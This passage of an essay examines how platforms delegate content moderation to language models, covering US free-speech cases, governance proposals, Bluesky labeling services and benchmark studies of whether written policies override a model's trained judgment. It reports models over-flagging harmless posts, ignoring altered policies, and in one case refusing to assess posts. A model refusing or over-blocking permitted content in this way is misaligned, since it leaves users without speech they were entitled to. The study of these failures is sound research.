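American judges have faced the same problem in constitutional law. Texas and Florida passed laws restricting how large platforms moderate posts, and NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged them. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts. The majority also explained that Facebook and YouTube make expressive choices when they use their own standards to decide what to show in their main feeds. The First Amendment protects those choices from government interference.

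Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined that opinion and wrote a concurrence, a separate opinion that does not bind other courts. She contrasted two cases. In the first, people at a platform decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate, and they build an algorithm to find and delete them. The Constitution protects that decision even if the algorithm does nearly all the deleting. In the second, the owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and tell it only to remove whatever is "hateful", and a language model determines what that word covers. Barrett asked whether a human being has then made an expressive choice. She didn't answer, and wrote that the facts of a particular case might count for or against the company.

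In her second case, a platform gives the model a single word, such as "hateful", and lets it decide what the word means. If no person chose what to exclude, a removal may not be anyone's speech, and a state would have more freedom to override it. A platform that delegates this way could therefore weaken its own legal protection.

The platform has a reasonable claim to be the author even so. The majority in Moody relied on an earlier case about the organisers of a parade, who admitted almost everyone and had no particular message, yet kept the right to turn away a group they objected to. A platform could argue that "no hate" is likewise a choice, however blurred its edges. Some lawyers go further and treat the decision to use a certain mechanism as editorial in itself, a view reported in the Daily Journal's *Is an algorithmic feed speech?*

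*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) argues that a developer's choices of training data, alignment objectives and guardrails are protected editorial control. The argument is about AI output in general. If it also holds for moderation, the developer is at least a co-author of every removal its model makes. Critics of delegation might welcome that description, but the argument would also give the developer a constitutional defence against the regulation many of them want.

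Barrett's doubts may carry unusual weight because, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), she was one of only five justices who joined the majority opinion in full. An earlier post on the blog, *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*, listed her among four justices who had raised the issue.

The later rulings that draw on her concurrence have dealt with other uses of algorithms. In September 2025 a federal appeals court considered a California law on personalised feeds for minors. Judge Nelson (2025) wrote in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* that an algorithm is more likely to be expressive the more it carries out human editorial directions. By that measure, a model given a detailed policy would be more likely to count as expressive than a model given one word. The court also held that judges need to know how each company's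 algorithm works, so it refused to let NetChoice challenge the feed restrictions on its members' behalf.

*TikTok After Moody*, a student note by Zhao from Harvard Law School, reports that at least ten attorneys general have defeated TikTok's attempts to dismiss state-court claims that its recommendations harm young people. Some of the judges reasoned that a feed that merely follows each user's behaviour does not express the platform's views. Zhao regards moderation as different because it embodies a company's own content standards. That is clearly true when the company has written the standards, but less clear when the standard is a single word and the model supplies the rest.

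Zhao also disputes the view of Jack Balkin, a law professor who argues that algorithms pursue human goals because people programmed them to. Zhao answers that if showing users "relevant" posts counted as a message, even a plain chronological feed could count as one. This reply is weaker against an instruction to remove hateful posts, which is at least a judgment about content.

A federal judge stretched the concurrence furthest in Garcia v. Character Technologies. In her order, excerpted in Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, she calls Barrett's opinion "instructive" on whether a chatbot's output is speech. The case concerns what a chatbot writes, so it is only indirect evidence about moderation. The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from FIRE, a free-speech organisation, calls the judge's reliance on Barrett misplaced, and a commentary from AEI, a Washington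 think tank, dismisses the opinion as a "solo, speculative concurrence".

### Influence and control

A developer can fill a gap in a platform's rules without governing the platform. Judges consult dictionaries to interpret statutes, and this does not make the publishers lawmakers. The editors were not trying to decide the case, the judge could have chosen another dictionary, and the legislature can define the word itself next time. A platform can similarly define "hateful", try another model, or reverse a removal it dislikes. The comparison fails in one important respect, because a platform cannot read a model's definition of "hateful" before relying on it, whereas a judge can read a dictionary's definition first.

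Wisniak concedes much of this in recommending that platforms test models on difficult and culturally specific posts, ask developers about training data and known biases, and use several models so they don't depend on one. The recommendations also include contracts with performance standards, audit rights and clear liability for harm. A platform that did all of this would have about as much control over its model as Facebook had over its reviewers in India, and perhaps more.

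Few platforms could test a model thoroughly, negotiate audit rights and switch models when necessary. Tests reveal only the problems that someone thought to look for, and a platform that has never considered whether generations are a protected group won't test how the model handles posts attacking boomers. A forum with two volunteer moderators can't negotiate audit rights with Google. Switching models also takes work, because staff may have spent weeks adjusting a policy's wording to one model's quirks. It helps only if the new model decides the disputed posts differently.

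The developer is like a company that chooses a phone's default settings. Owners can change them, but most never look, so the company's choices shape what millions of people do. Calling the developer the rule-maker is an exaggeration for Meta or Spotify, which have policy staff and can measure what a model does. It is closer to the truth for a forum owner who types one word into a prompt, even though the developer never had that forum in mind. It is accurate when a developer draws up categories for a guard model and a platform adopts them unchanged.

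### Keeping the choice and the responsibility

Critics can also argue that a platform should answer for an AI model's moderation decisions, just as it should for a contractor's, because the platform picked the model, wrote the prompt, set the threshold and decided what happens to a flagged post. It can also restore the post without understanding anything about the model.

Some American judges have reasoned along these lines. In 2024, Justice Samuel Alito wrote in Moody that whoever exercises editorial discretion accepts legal and reputational responsibility for the content, a passage quoted in the Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak*. The same year, in Anderson v. TikTok, a federal appeals court treated a platform's algorithmic selection of videos as the platform's own speech. That selection therefore fell outside Section 230, which generally shields platforms from liability for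 what their users post. In April 2026, two judges on another appeals court wrote in Doe v. Meta Platforms that they too would narrow that protection.

Calvert (2026) argues in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* that this confuses two areas of law. A right to arrange other people's posts does not turn each post into the platform's own words, so a platform can have both the right and the immunity. Whichever side is correct about the statute, these cases concern harm from posts that a platform promoted, so they offer little to someone whose post a model wrongly removed.

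The principle still limits what a platform can consistently say. If it tells a court that its removals express its editorial judgment, it has accepted that those decisions were its own, and it can't easily tell users that the model was to blame.

But being responsible for a removal does not mean the platform understands why it happened. A platform can put back one comment about boomers on request. To prevent the next hundred removals, it has to find out what the model is reacting to, and Wisniak warns that even the developer may not know. The platform can then try a clearer sentence in the policy, a different model or a human reviewer, all of which cost money. It has much more reason to spend that money, and to demand test results and audit rights from the developer, if it must answer for wrongful removals than if it can blame the developer.

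## Human judgment for hard cases, or choice for communities

Some writers accept that models will moderate many posts but want to limit what platforms delegate to them. Under one proposal, people decide the hard cases and outsiders check the whole system. Under another, users or communities choose who moderates for them, so that no single model's judgment applies to everyone.

### What accuracy leaves out

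When Meta says that its models make 13% fewer mistakes than people, it assumes that each decision is either right or wrong. Huang (2024) argues in *Content Moderation by LLM* that a minority of posts have no agreed right answer. Platforms score models against human decisions, but humans disagree with each other. In the twenty years to June 2024, the US Supreme Court decided 43 free speech cases, and at least one justice dissented in 26 of them. Moderators, who spend about 10 to 30 seconds on a post, are unlikely to agree more often.

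Huang therefore wants platforms to aim for legitimacy, which means users have good reason to accept the platform's power over what they say. In easy cases, such as obvious spam, platforms mostly need to decide correctly and quickly, using a system whose workings are public. In hard cases, they need to offer reasons the losing side can respect and give users a chance to be heard.

A case can be hard because the facts are unclear. "William is such a Cheesehead" is a friendly remark about a Green Bay Packers fan to an American, but a Dutch reader may see a wartime slur. The rule may also be vague. Meta's ban on "support or praise" for dangerous people gave no examples of either, and Meta once used it to remove a quotation that a user had wrongly attributed to Joseph Goebbels. Sometimes two rules or values conflict, as when Facebook removed the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War for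 child nudity and later restored it for its historical importance. Sometimes the rule is clear but applying it seems wrong. Facebook's rules forbade negative claims about a person's character, so it removed a comment that called another user a "cowardly bot". The Oversight Board agreed that the comment broke the rule but overturned the removal, citing Facebook's own values and human rights law.

The last example is awkward for supporters of policy-as-prompt because a model that followed Facebook's written policy perfectly would have removed the comment, and the Board would still have called the removal a mistake.

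### Four jobs for a model

Huang argues that language models should not replace older classifiers on easy cases, because the classifiers are faster, cheaper and usually good enough. Huang also argues that they should not replace experts on hard cases, because experts still judge better. The cost argument is weaker at Meta, which is mainly using models to replace human reviewers, who are slower than the models.

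Huang proposes four other uses. A model can sort hard cases from easy ones, draft explanations of decisions, give reviewers background information, and talk with users who want to contest a decision or comment on a rule. In this workflow, older classifiers first divide posts by category and decide those in the supposedly simple categories, such as child sexual abuse material and pirated content. A language model screens posts in contested categories, such as hate speech, and sends the doubtful ones to people. A reviewer who gets the comment about boomers could ask the model how people in that town use "gone", make a decision, and have the model write up the reasons. If the user still objects, an expert can take over.

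Huang cites research in which models that struggled to judge a post could still explain the verdict well once a human had supplied it. Having models draft explanations would save reviewers time, but a model may justify a wrong verdict as fluently as a right one. The explanation might also give the user a plausible case for the removal rather than the reviewer's actual reason. A platform could reduce this problem by requiring reviewers to record their own reason, even in a few words, before the model drafts the explanation.

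Meta already offers a limited form of the conversation with users. Its AI support assistant lets people track content removals and appeal decisions, according to OnMSFT. Huang would go further, for example by letting users supply missing context and challenge the reasoning.

### Holding the system to account

Handling individual cases better may leave the important decisions unchanged. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) objects to the common picture of moderation as a court system, in which a platform applies rules to one post after another and corrects errors on appeal. She argues that on large platforms, more appeal rights produce "accountability theatre", and that regulators should instead examine the decisions a platform makes before any particular post comes up for review.

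She gave an example when she spoke to Hendrix in *The Sunday Show* (2022). In one quarter, the Oversight Board received twenty times as many appeals from people whose own posts Facebook had removed as from people who wanted someone else's post removed. People care more about their own posts, and Facebook was presumably not twenty times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up. A system that learns mainly from appeals will therefore get much less information about the harmful posts it missed.

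Douek would have platforms publish annual plans for enforcing their rules, report on whether they followed those plans, and submit to audits. She would also separate the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth or lobbying. Elkin-Koren and Perel (2023) likewise recommend separating functions, and also propose algorithms designed to contest the platform's own, modeled on opposing sides in court.

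Douek made her argument before platforms gave language models much of this work, but it applies well to delegation. A platform makes its main choices about a model before the model reviews any posts, and a successful appeal doesn't change them. Auditors could ask why the platform chose that model and check how the model handles a few thousand borderline posts.

Kate Klonick, another scholar of platform governance, replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* that academics had been describing moderation as a system for years. She also argued that any such system includes individual cases, and that treating the two approaches as alternatives endangers protections that users have only recently won. The two scholars are closer than the exchange suggests, since Douek accepts that a single error can warn of a wider failure. A platform needs both complaints, which reveal problems, and audits,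 which measure how common they are.

Douek also questions the assumption that human review makes decisions more accurate, and asks for data to support it. This is less of a problem for Huang than it seems, because Huang sends hard cases to people largely so that someone can explain the decisions and answer for them. That would matter even if a model agreed with the experts as often as human reviewers do.

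### The Oversight Board's conditions

The Oversight Board has moved towards this wider kind of review. A few days after Meta announced its plan in March 2026, the Board's four co-chairs responded in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by Aswad, Carozza and colleagues. They welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations, less harm to reviewers and better moderation in languages that platforms have neglected. Meta had said its systems would work in 98% of the languages people use online.

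The co-chairs objected to models "effectively deciding what speech should stay on platforms" without human rights necessarily at their core, but they did not ask Meta to stop using them. They asked technology companies to explain how they align their models with human rights standards, audit how the models perform, and retrain them with human involvement. They also urged Meta to publish its test results, including results from different cultures and conflict zones, which would be far more than the error rates it has published.

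On 1 October the Oversight Board opened research into guidance for the whole industry, described in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The research will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system. The Board also asked the public how platforms should route posts, when they should escalate them to people, and how to test the models. The report had apparently not appeared by 5 December 2026. On 2 December, the Board announced a more traditional case, about an Instagram account that Meta disabled because its profile picture showed Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders and its name contained a racial slur.

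The Board should learn things from confidential access that it couldn't learn from any number of appeals. But readers may have to trust conclusions they can't check, and Meta funds the Board, as Constantin (2026) notes in *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns*, an article on the Board's July test of what chatbots refuse to write. The report will be more useful if the Board can publish at least the error rates it saw.

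### Who decides which cases are hard?

People can judge the hard cases only if those cases reach them. In Huang's workflow, a model does much of the sorting, usually based on how confident it is. With an open-weight model, a platform can read the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. With a closed model, the platform can ask the same question several times and see whether the answer changes, or ask the model to rate its confidence. Huang concedes that all these measures are imperfect, that models tend to be overconfident, and that their uncertainty doesn't always match human disagreement.

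A model that classifies "can't wait till they're all gone" as an obvious death wish will remove the comment without sending it to a human reviewer. Its built-in judgment then determines both the outcome and whether the case needed human review. A model can just as easily miss a hateful comment. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, told the Oversight Board that some users refer to Jews with a juice box emoji because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A model that hasn't learned this code may classify such a comment, with high confidence, as being about drinks.

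Sorting cases by category has the same weakness. Huang treats child sexual abuse material as an easy category, but in Willner's example even experienced Facebook employees disagreed about which of this material to report. The Napalm Girl photograph, which Huang counts as a hard case, shows a naked child, so a classifier might well treat it as an easy case and remove it at the first step.

People miss hard cases too. On 20 October the Board criticised Meta for wrongly acting against an Instagram account of the American "No Kings" protest movement and for restricting advertising accounts linked to President Lula during Brazil's election campaign. The Board said Meta should have escalated the Brazilian case to specialist reviewers (IANS, *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors*, 2026). It also asked why the accounts were not in Cross-Check, a programme that gives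 prominent accounts extra human review before Meta acts. Language models may not have been involved in either error. But if Meta's safeguards failed for accounts linked to a sitting president, they will probably also fail when a less famous user posts an ambiguous joke.

Huang's other sorting method is to have a person and a model judge the same post and treat disagreement as a sign of difficulty. This can catch mistakes the model makes confidently, but a platform that did it for every post would save no labour. It is more practical for people to check a random sample of the posts the model decides alone. Suppose a model handles 100,000 posts, of which experts would call 5,000 hard. It sends 10,000 to people, including 3,500 of the hard ones, and decides the other 90,000 alone. About one in sixty of those is hard, so a sample of 900 should include around 15. That is enough to show staff what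 sort of hard post the model fails to send to people, though probably not enough to reveal a problem that affects one small language community.

The platform also decides how much doubt is enough to send a case to a person. Huang suggests sending more cases to human reviewers during a crisis. A company can also raise the threshold to cut its review budget, and users couldn't tell. Under Douek's approach, an auditor would ask to see the threshold.

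### Choosing a moderator on Bluesky

All of this leaves one company in charge of the rules. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, gives users some choice over who moderates what they see. It runs on an open technical standard called the AT Protocol, which lets different organisations operate different parts of the network, including labelling services, or "labelers".

A labelling service attaches labels such as "rude", "satire" or "politics" to posts or accounts without deleting them. The service's operator gives each label a name, a description and a default setting. Subscribers can choose whether their app hides posts with that label, shows a warning first, or ignores the label. When subscribers report a post, they choose which of their services receives the report. Bluesky says a service might produce its labels using AI models, community votes or analysis of networks of accounts.

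The choice has limits. Bluesky built its own moderation service into its app, so independent services can add to its decisions but not replace them. Users who dislike Bluesky's decisions have to switch to another app on the same network. The companies that run the underlying infrastructure can still remove material that is illegal to host, such as child sexual abuse images.

Bluesky's own service also works on a scale that volunteers would struggle to match. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) counted 10,681,824 labels that the service applied to posts in 2025. According to its *Labeling Services Microgrants* page, Bluesky set aside $10,000 to encourage alternatives, enough for twenty grants of $500, and was no longer taking applications as of 2025.

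Researchers call the general idea middleware. Outside companies or groups use an open standard to provide functions such as moderation or recommendation on top of a social network. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) observes that few platforms have opened their core services this way, and doubts whether outsiders could match the recommendation systems of large platforms. A moderation service has an easier task because it can limit itself to the posts its subscribers report.

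On Mastodon, a network of separately run servers that exchange posts, communities make the choice instead. The people who run each server set its rules. The law professor Rozenshtein values this arrangement because no single group of moderators can control public debate. He warns that it would require many more users to help moderate, and that social media tends to concentrate in a few companies unless public policy counteracts this.

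### A labelling service that runs on a model

A language model could do some of the work that Rozenshtein thinks such networks need. Suppose a charity for older people wants to protect its members from abuse about their age. It writes a half-page policy instructing the model to label posts that wish death or harm on people because of their age, including euphemisms such as "gone", but to leave alone complaints about housing and jokes that older people make about themselves.

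When a subscriber reports a post, the charity's software sends the policy and the post to an open-weight model. If the model classifies the post as a violation, the service publishes the label "age abuse", and its subscribers' apps hide the post or show a warning. A volunteer could check the model's decision before the label is published. The tools for this largely exist. The AT Protocol's guide *Moderation in the Atmosphere* describes Osprey, a program that runs posts through written rules, can call a fine-tuned language model, and can act on the result or leave the decision to a person.

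Mastodon servers could do much the same. For *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (2024), researchers instructed small open models to judge whether posts complied with a community's rules. They chose models that could run on the same machine as the Mastodon server, which keeps costs down and avoids sending members' posts to an outside company.

The charity still delegates whatever its half page leaves open, but a bad decision does less damage than it would on Facebook. The post stays up for everyone else, and subscribers who think the service too strict can leave it. Authors benefit less, because they can't choose which services label them. Some will also have nobody to complain to, since Bluesky treats an appeal as another kind of report, which a service may decline to accept. A filter also doesn't help much when the harm comes from other readers. If someone publishes a woman's home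 address, hiding the post from her doesn't protect her from the people who can still see it.

### Many services, one model

The main objection is that users could choose between dozens of services and still get one model's judgment. Small services will probably end up using the cheapest open-weight model that is good enough. Their policies may differ, but in cases those policies don't cover, the same training will determine the decision.

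Suppose ten services forbid slurs, but none of their rules mention people who use a slur about themselves. If all ten rely on the same model and it treats every use as an attack, they will all hide the same group's conversations, and switching between services won't help that group. *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (2025), which proposes using models to push harmful posts down a feed, warns that bias from training data could marginalise minority perspectives.

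How serious this is depends partly on steerability, the extent to which changing the written policy changes the model's decisions. One service could add a sentence about reclaimed slurs to offer its subscribers something the other nine don't, but the sentence would make little difference unless the model were highly steerable. A service can also avoid the problem by having people make the decisions. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) infers that people made Bluesky's own decisions to label posts as rude, intolerant or threatening, because the labels appeared after long and irregular delays.

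Researchers can at least test this objection on Bluesky, where labels are public. They can take posts that several services have examined and count how often the services disagree, which nobody outside Meta can do with Meta's moderation. Missing labels are harder to interpret, because a service that didn't label a post may have approved it or may never have looked at it.

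## Does a written policy override the model's own judgment?

Researchers can test in two ways whether a platform's written policy determines a model's decisions. They can change the policy and see whether the decisions change too, or give several models the same policy and see whether their decisions match. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) did both in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, the fullest test on real posts. They gave Bluesky's moderation policy to twelve general-purpose models that read both text and images, then compared the results with decisions made by humans and by Bluesky's own system.

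### A test on 4,000 Bluesky posts

Their benchmark, ModerationBench, has four sets of 1,000 posts from 2025:

- a random sample of the whole network
- posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, spread over nine labels such as "rude", "threat" and "porn"
- look-alikes, which closely resemble the labelled posts but which Bluesky had left alone
- posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities, which show how often a model raises a false alarm

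Two researchers read every post and decided whether it met Bluesky's short definition of any label, and a third settled the disagreements they could not resolve. They judged that 2.7% of the random posts broke the rules, along with 83.7% of the labelled posts, 34.6% of the look-alikes and none of the organisations' posts. Bluesky allows much of this material if it carries a label, so a "flag" from a model here means that the post should be labelled, not necessarily that it should be removed.

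The models received the policy at several levels of detail, and the comment about boomers shows what each level adds. The shortest version has only the labels and their one-sentence definitions. It defines "intolerant" as covering discrimination against protected groups but doesn't list those groups. The rationale, Bluesky's Community Guidelines, adds that age is a protected characteristic. The detailed rules add what each label covers and leaves out, including that dark humour and exaggeration without threatening intent are not threats. The complete policy has 177 rules in about 3,000 words.

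The study's main score is F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). F1 stays close to the lower of the two, so a system must do well on both to score high. Bluesky's own system had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12 on the random posts. The average of those is 0.56, but its F1 was 0.22. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 0.60 with the complete policy.

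Models given only the labels flagged far more random posts than the human annotators did. Detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. The rationale alone helped less, and adding it to the detailed rules sometimes slightly increased flagging.

The effect of the policy is concentrated in the few borderline posts, which are also the ones users argue about. On the random posts, two of the best open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, kept the same verdict on 95% and 96% of posts whichever version of the policy they had, but almost all of those posts are harmless under any version. A model that goes from flagging 8% of posts to flagging 4% has halved its flagging while changing its verdict on about one post in 25.

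The detailed rules came from the documentation of Hive, a company whose image classifier Bluesky uses, because Bluesky does not publish the instructions it gives its human moderators. Majumdar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet turn that documentation into policy points. The annotators worked from the short definitions and their own notes on edge cases. The higher scores therefore show that the extra text brought the models' judgments closer to those of the human annotators, but not that the models followed every sentence of it.

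### One policy, two models

Suppose a network with the same share of violations (2.7%) receives 10 million posts, so about 270,000 break the rules. Gemini 3.5 has a recall of 0.67, so it finds 0.67 × 270,000 = 180,900 of them. Its precision is 0.55, which means 55% of the posts it flags break the rules. It therefore flags 180,900 ÷ 0.55, or about 329,000 posts, of which about 148,000 broke no rule. The same calculation works for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which received the identical policy, and for Bluesky's system.

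| | Gemini 3.5 | GPT-5.6 | Bluesky's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision / recall | 0.55 / 0.67 | 0.31 / 0.58 | 1.00 / 0.12 |
| Violations found | 180,900 | 156,600 | 32,400 |
| Posts flagged in total | 329,000 | 505,000 | 32,400 |
| Posts wrongly flagged | 148,000 | 349,000 | 0 |
| Violations missed | 89,100 | 113,400 | 237,600 |

A platform that switched from Gemini 3.5 to GPT-5.6 without changing its policy would wrongly flag about 200,000 more posts. F1 doesn't fully capture what matters to a platform. GPT-5.6 has an F1 of 0.41, nearly twice the score of Bluesky's system, but a platform that cares most about avoiding wrongful flags might still prefer Bluesky's.

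These totals are much less exact than they look, because the random set contained only about 27 violating posts. The published recall figures fit a count of 24 even better, perhaps because a few posts were not scored. If the count was 24, Gemini 3.5 found 16 violations and GPT-5.6 found 14, a difference of only two posts. The gap in false alarms is more reliable, at about 13 against 31, but with counts this small, chance could easily put the first number anywhere from 7 to 22 and the second from 21 to 44. Bluesky's perfect precision is based on only a handful of posts. In the set that Bluesky had labelled, the annotators judged that roughly one post in six needed no label.

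The human verdicts are uncertain too. The two annotators, who were not professional moderators, at first disagreed about 31 of the random posts, more than they finally counted as violations. Some of the flags counted as wrong may be on posts that one annotator would also have flagged.

The gap between the two models also appeared when the researchers replaced the detailed rules with examples of Bluesky's past decisions. Gemini 3.5 flagged 3.0% of the random posts and GPT-5.6 flagged 7.8%. But on posts that Bluesky had already labelled, the leading models all had an F1 of about 0.92, and with the complete policy none of them flagged any of the organisations' posts. A detailed policy changes a model's decisions considerably. The choice of model hardly matters in clear cases, but it still determines which borderline posts are flagged.

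### The rules that models cite

The researchers also asked models to quote the parts of the policy that supported each verdict on the labelled posts. Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the 177 rules, and Qwen 3.5 never cited 47.5%. Neither model ever cited 40.1% of the rules.

This does not prove that the models ignored half the policy. Bluesky's guidelines also cover phishing, copyright and ban evasion, which few of the posts in this set would involve. The models also chose their quotations after giving a verdict, so a quotation may justify the verdict without having caused it. Still, a platform can't assume that adding a rule will have any effect.

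The citations are more informative when the models disagree. When Gemma 4 labelled a post as rude and Qwen 3.5 considered it acceptable, Gemma tended to cite the policy's definition of "rude", while Qwen cited its exception for crude language that isn't an attack on anyone. Two of the researchers judged these disputes and agreed on which model had made the better decision in only 40% of cases. The policy can support either verdict, and the model's built-in judgment determines which passage it relies on.

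### When the policy contradicts the training

ModerationBench alone can't settle whether a written policy overrides a model's own judgment, because Bluesky's policy mostly agrees with what developers already train their models to treat as harmful. A stricter test needs policies that conflict with that training.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, wrote such policies and tested them on 13 models released between 2024 and March 2026. The evidence is indirect because the models mainly judged requests to chatbots rather than platform posts. Average accuracy under a conventional definition of unsafe content was almost the same whether or not the models received the definition. Agreement with human labels under a conventional policy is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the policy.

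The researchers then changed the definition. One version classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sex as unsafe. Another classified neutral information on five sensitive topics as unsafe, so a question about where to find help for self-harm would count as a violation. The models should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts on a set of prompts in four languages, but they changed about 5% on average.

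Models did better with an absurd policy that defined only ball sports as unsafe, and most correctly allowed requests they would normally treat as harmful. Anthropic's Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, still got between 15% and 45% of these wrong. One possible explanation is that models return to their usual verdicts when a policy resembles the usual one, but have only the text to rely on when the policy is bizarre. If that is right, platforms run the greatest risk when their rules look conventional but differ on a single point, as when a community lets members use a slur about themselves or a forum permits advice on safer drug doses.

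Results for images are similar. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 265 images with several policies from settings such as mainstream social media, medical education and family services. Nearly every image was acceptable under some policies and violated others. A medical photograph showing nudity, for instance, might be allowed on a teaching site and forbidden on a family one. To determine the correct answer for each pairing, the researchers had AI models record facts about each image, such as whether it showed nudity or a medical setting, and then had a program apply each policy's rules to those facts.

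The main score counts a pair of opposite cases as correct only if the model gets both right. A model that blocks every risky-looking image scores zero, however many violations it catches. Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6 out of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8, and Meta's guard model Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6. Tossing a coin for each verdict would get both cases right about a quarter of the time, so the lowest scores suggest that those models often gave an image the same verdict whatever the policy. The answer key has errors, but far too few to explain a score of 1.6, since people who judged the cases without seeing the key agreed with it 88% to 90% of the time.

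*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) found models much more responsive. Its models judged records of what AI agents had done, so this evidence is also indirect. When the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the model, and nearly all changed in the expected direction. The researchers deliberately included many ambiguous cases, which a change in strictness ought to affect. A model may also follow a generally looser policy more easily than one that reverses its view of one topic, because it can keep ranking cases the same way and only move the cut-off.

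Rewording the policy without changing its meaning also altered up to 9.1% of the same models' verdicts, beyond the changes from repeating the same prompt. In three of the four models, the most disruptive edit was moving an exception from the middle of a rule to a separate section at the start. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no such excess, so this weakness may shrink as models improve.

The wider literature is just as divided. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviews 287 papers that make claims about what standing instructions to language models can achieve. Some report that instructions reduce unsafe output or enforce a company's policy, and others that models do not follow them when values conflict. Several suggest that models align more reliably with values their developers defined in advance, such as helpfulness, than with values a user defines. The review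 sorts these claims without testing them and covers language models in general, so it too is indirect evidence about moderation. It does identify a mistake platforms can easily make, which is to treat an instruction's text as proof of how the system behaves.

The developer's rules occasionally stop a model from judging a post at all. Gemini 3.5 refused to assess up to 0.7% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled, while none of the open-weight models refused any. These refusals are a small example of the ranking that Neumann and colleagues described, which places a platform's policy below the developer's instructions.

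### Values or skill

When GPT-5.6 flags a post that Gemini 3.5 passes, one of them may have misread it, which is a failure of skill. Or both may have interpreted it correctly but applied different thresholds for rudeness, which is a difference in values. Explaining slang can correct a misreading but won't change a model's threshold for rudeness.

ModerationBench offers mixed evidence on whether GPT-5.6 applied a stricter standard than Gemini or was worse at telling violations from innocent posts. A stricter standard should flag more of both. With the complete policy, GPT-5.6 flagged many more innocent posts than Gemini but caught no more violations, which suggests it was worse at telling them apart. With examples in place of detailed rules, it caught 88% of violations to Gemini's 67%, at about half the precision, which is consistent with a stricter standard.

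Alloula and colleagues kept the content of their altered definitions but removed every reference to safety and asked models to sort requests into "category 1" and "category 2". The task required the same reading skill, yet the models changed their verdicts more than twice as often. Much of the earlier resistance must therefore have come from what the models associate with the words "safe" and "unsafe", not from a failure to understand the definition.

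Neutral names changed more verdicts but did not always make them more accurate. With the version that reversed the treatment of self-harm and sex, they raised accuracy on the multilingual prompts from 57.5% to 68.1%, about as high as under the conventional definition. With the stricter version, they barely changed accuracy when the models saw only the prompts, and lowered it from 68.4% to 49.4% when the models also saw the chatbots' answers. A platform could try neutral names in its own prompt with almost no effort, but it would have to check the results for each rule.

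A model's skill at applying a policy also matters. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models a chat conversation and a policy of about 20 rules and asked which rules the conversation broke. This evidence is again indirect, because the policies cover conversations between a user and a chatbot. The best model, GPT-5.5, identified the exact set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone. Its score fell to 35.3% when rules had exceptions and conditions, and to 12.9% when the researchers also rewrote the policies in invented terms so that the model could not rely on familiar ideas of harm.

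Scoring is strict because every rule in a set must be judged correctly. A model that judged each of 20 rules correctly 97% of the time would get the whole set right in only about 54% of cases. But invented terms made the task harder. If values were the only obstacle, the terms should have made it easier, as neutral names did for Alloula and colleagues. Part of the drop may have come from having to learn a new vocabulary during the task, so it doesn't measure reading skill alone.

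A written policy seems better at supplying knowledge a model lacks, such as the meaning of a coded word, than at getting the model to stop regarding something as harmful. When Alloula and colleagues added a short explanation of recent slang or events to each request, average F1 rose by 0.06 on a set built around terms from after July 2024. The explanations gave no consistent benefit on the multilingual set, where the models apparently knew most of the terms already.

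Another method is to remove differences in strictness before comparing models. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Reflection, does this by adjusting each model's threshold until it flags at most 5% of harmless items. On users' requests to a chatbot, the company's own guard model, Iris, had an F1 of 88.8%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, had 88.5%. At the 5% limit, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. The test covers chat conversations, so it is only indirect evidence about platform moderation, but it shows that models with nearly equal F1 scores can perform very differently when held to the same limit.

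It also points to a practical limit on a platform's control. Models that reason at length before answering tend to give probabilities close to 0 or 1. A platform can raise the threshold for flagging content to reduce false alarms, but because few probabilities lie in between, it also misses many true violations.

A two-step experiment could show why Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 disagree. Researchers would collect the posts on which the models differ and first ask each model factual questions, such as whether a remark is aimed at a person or whether the author is quoting someone. Wrong answers would suggest that the disagreement comes from a lack of skill. Where both models had the facts right, the researchers would repeat the moderation question with neutral category names. If the disagreement disappeared, the models' associations with harm would be the likely cause. If it remained, the policy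 might be unclear, and human readers would probably disagree as well.

Even this wouldn't sort every case neatly, because a model applies skill and values in a single calculation. Recognising that "can't wait till they're all gone" might be a wish for people's deaths takes skill, while deciding how much benefit of the doubt to give the writer depends on values.

### Do specially trained models follow policies better?

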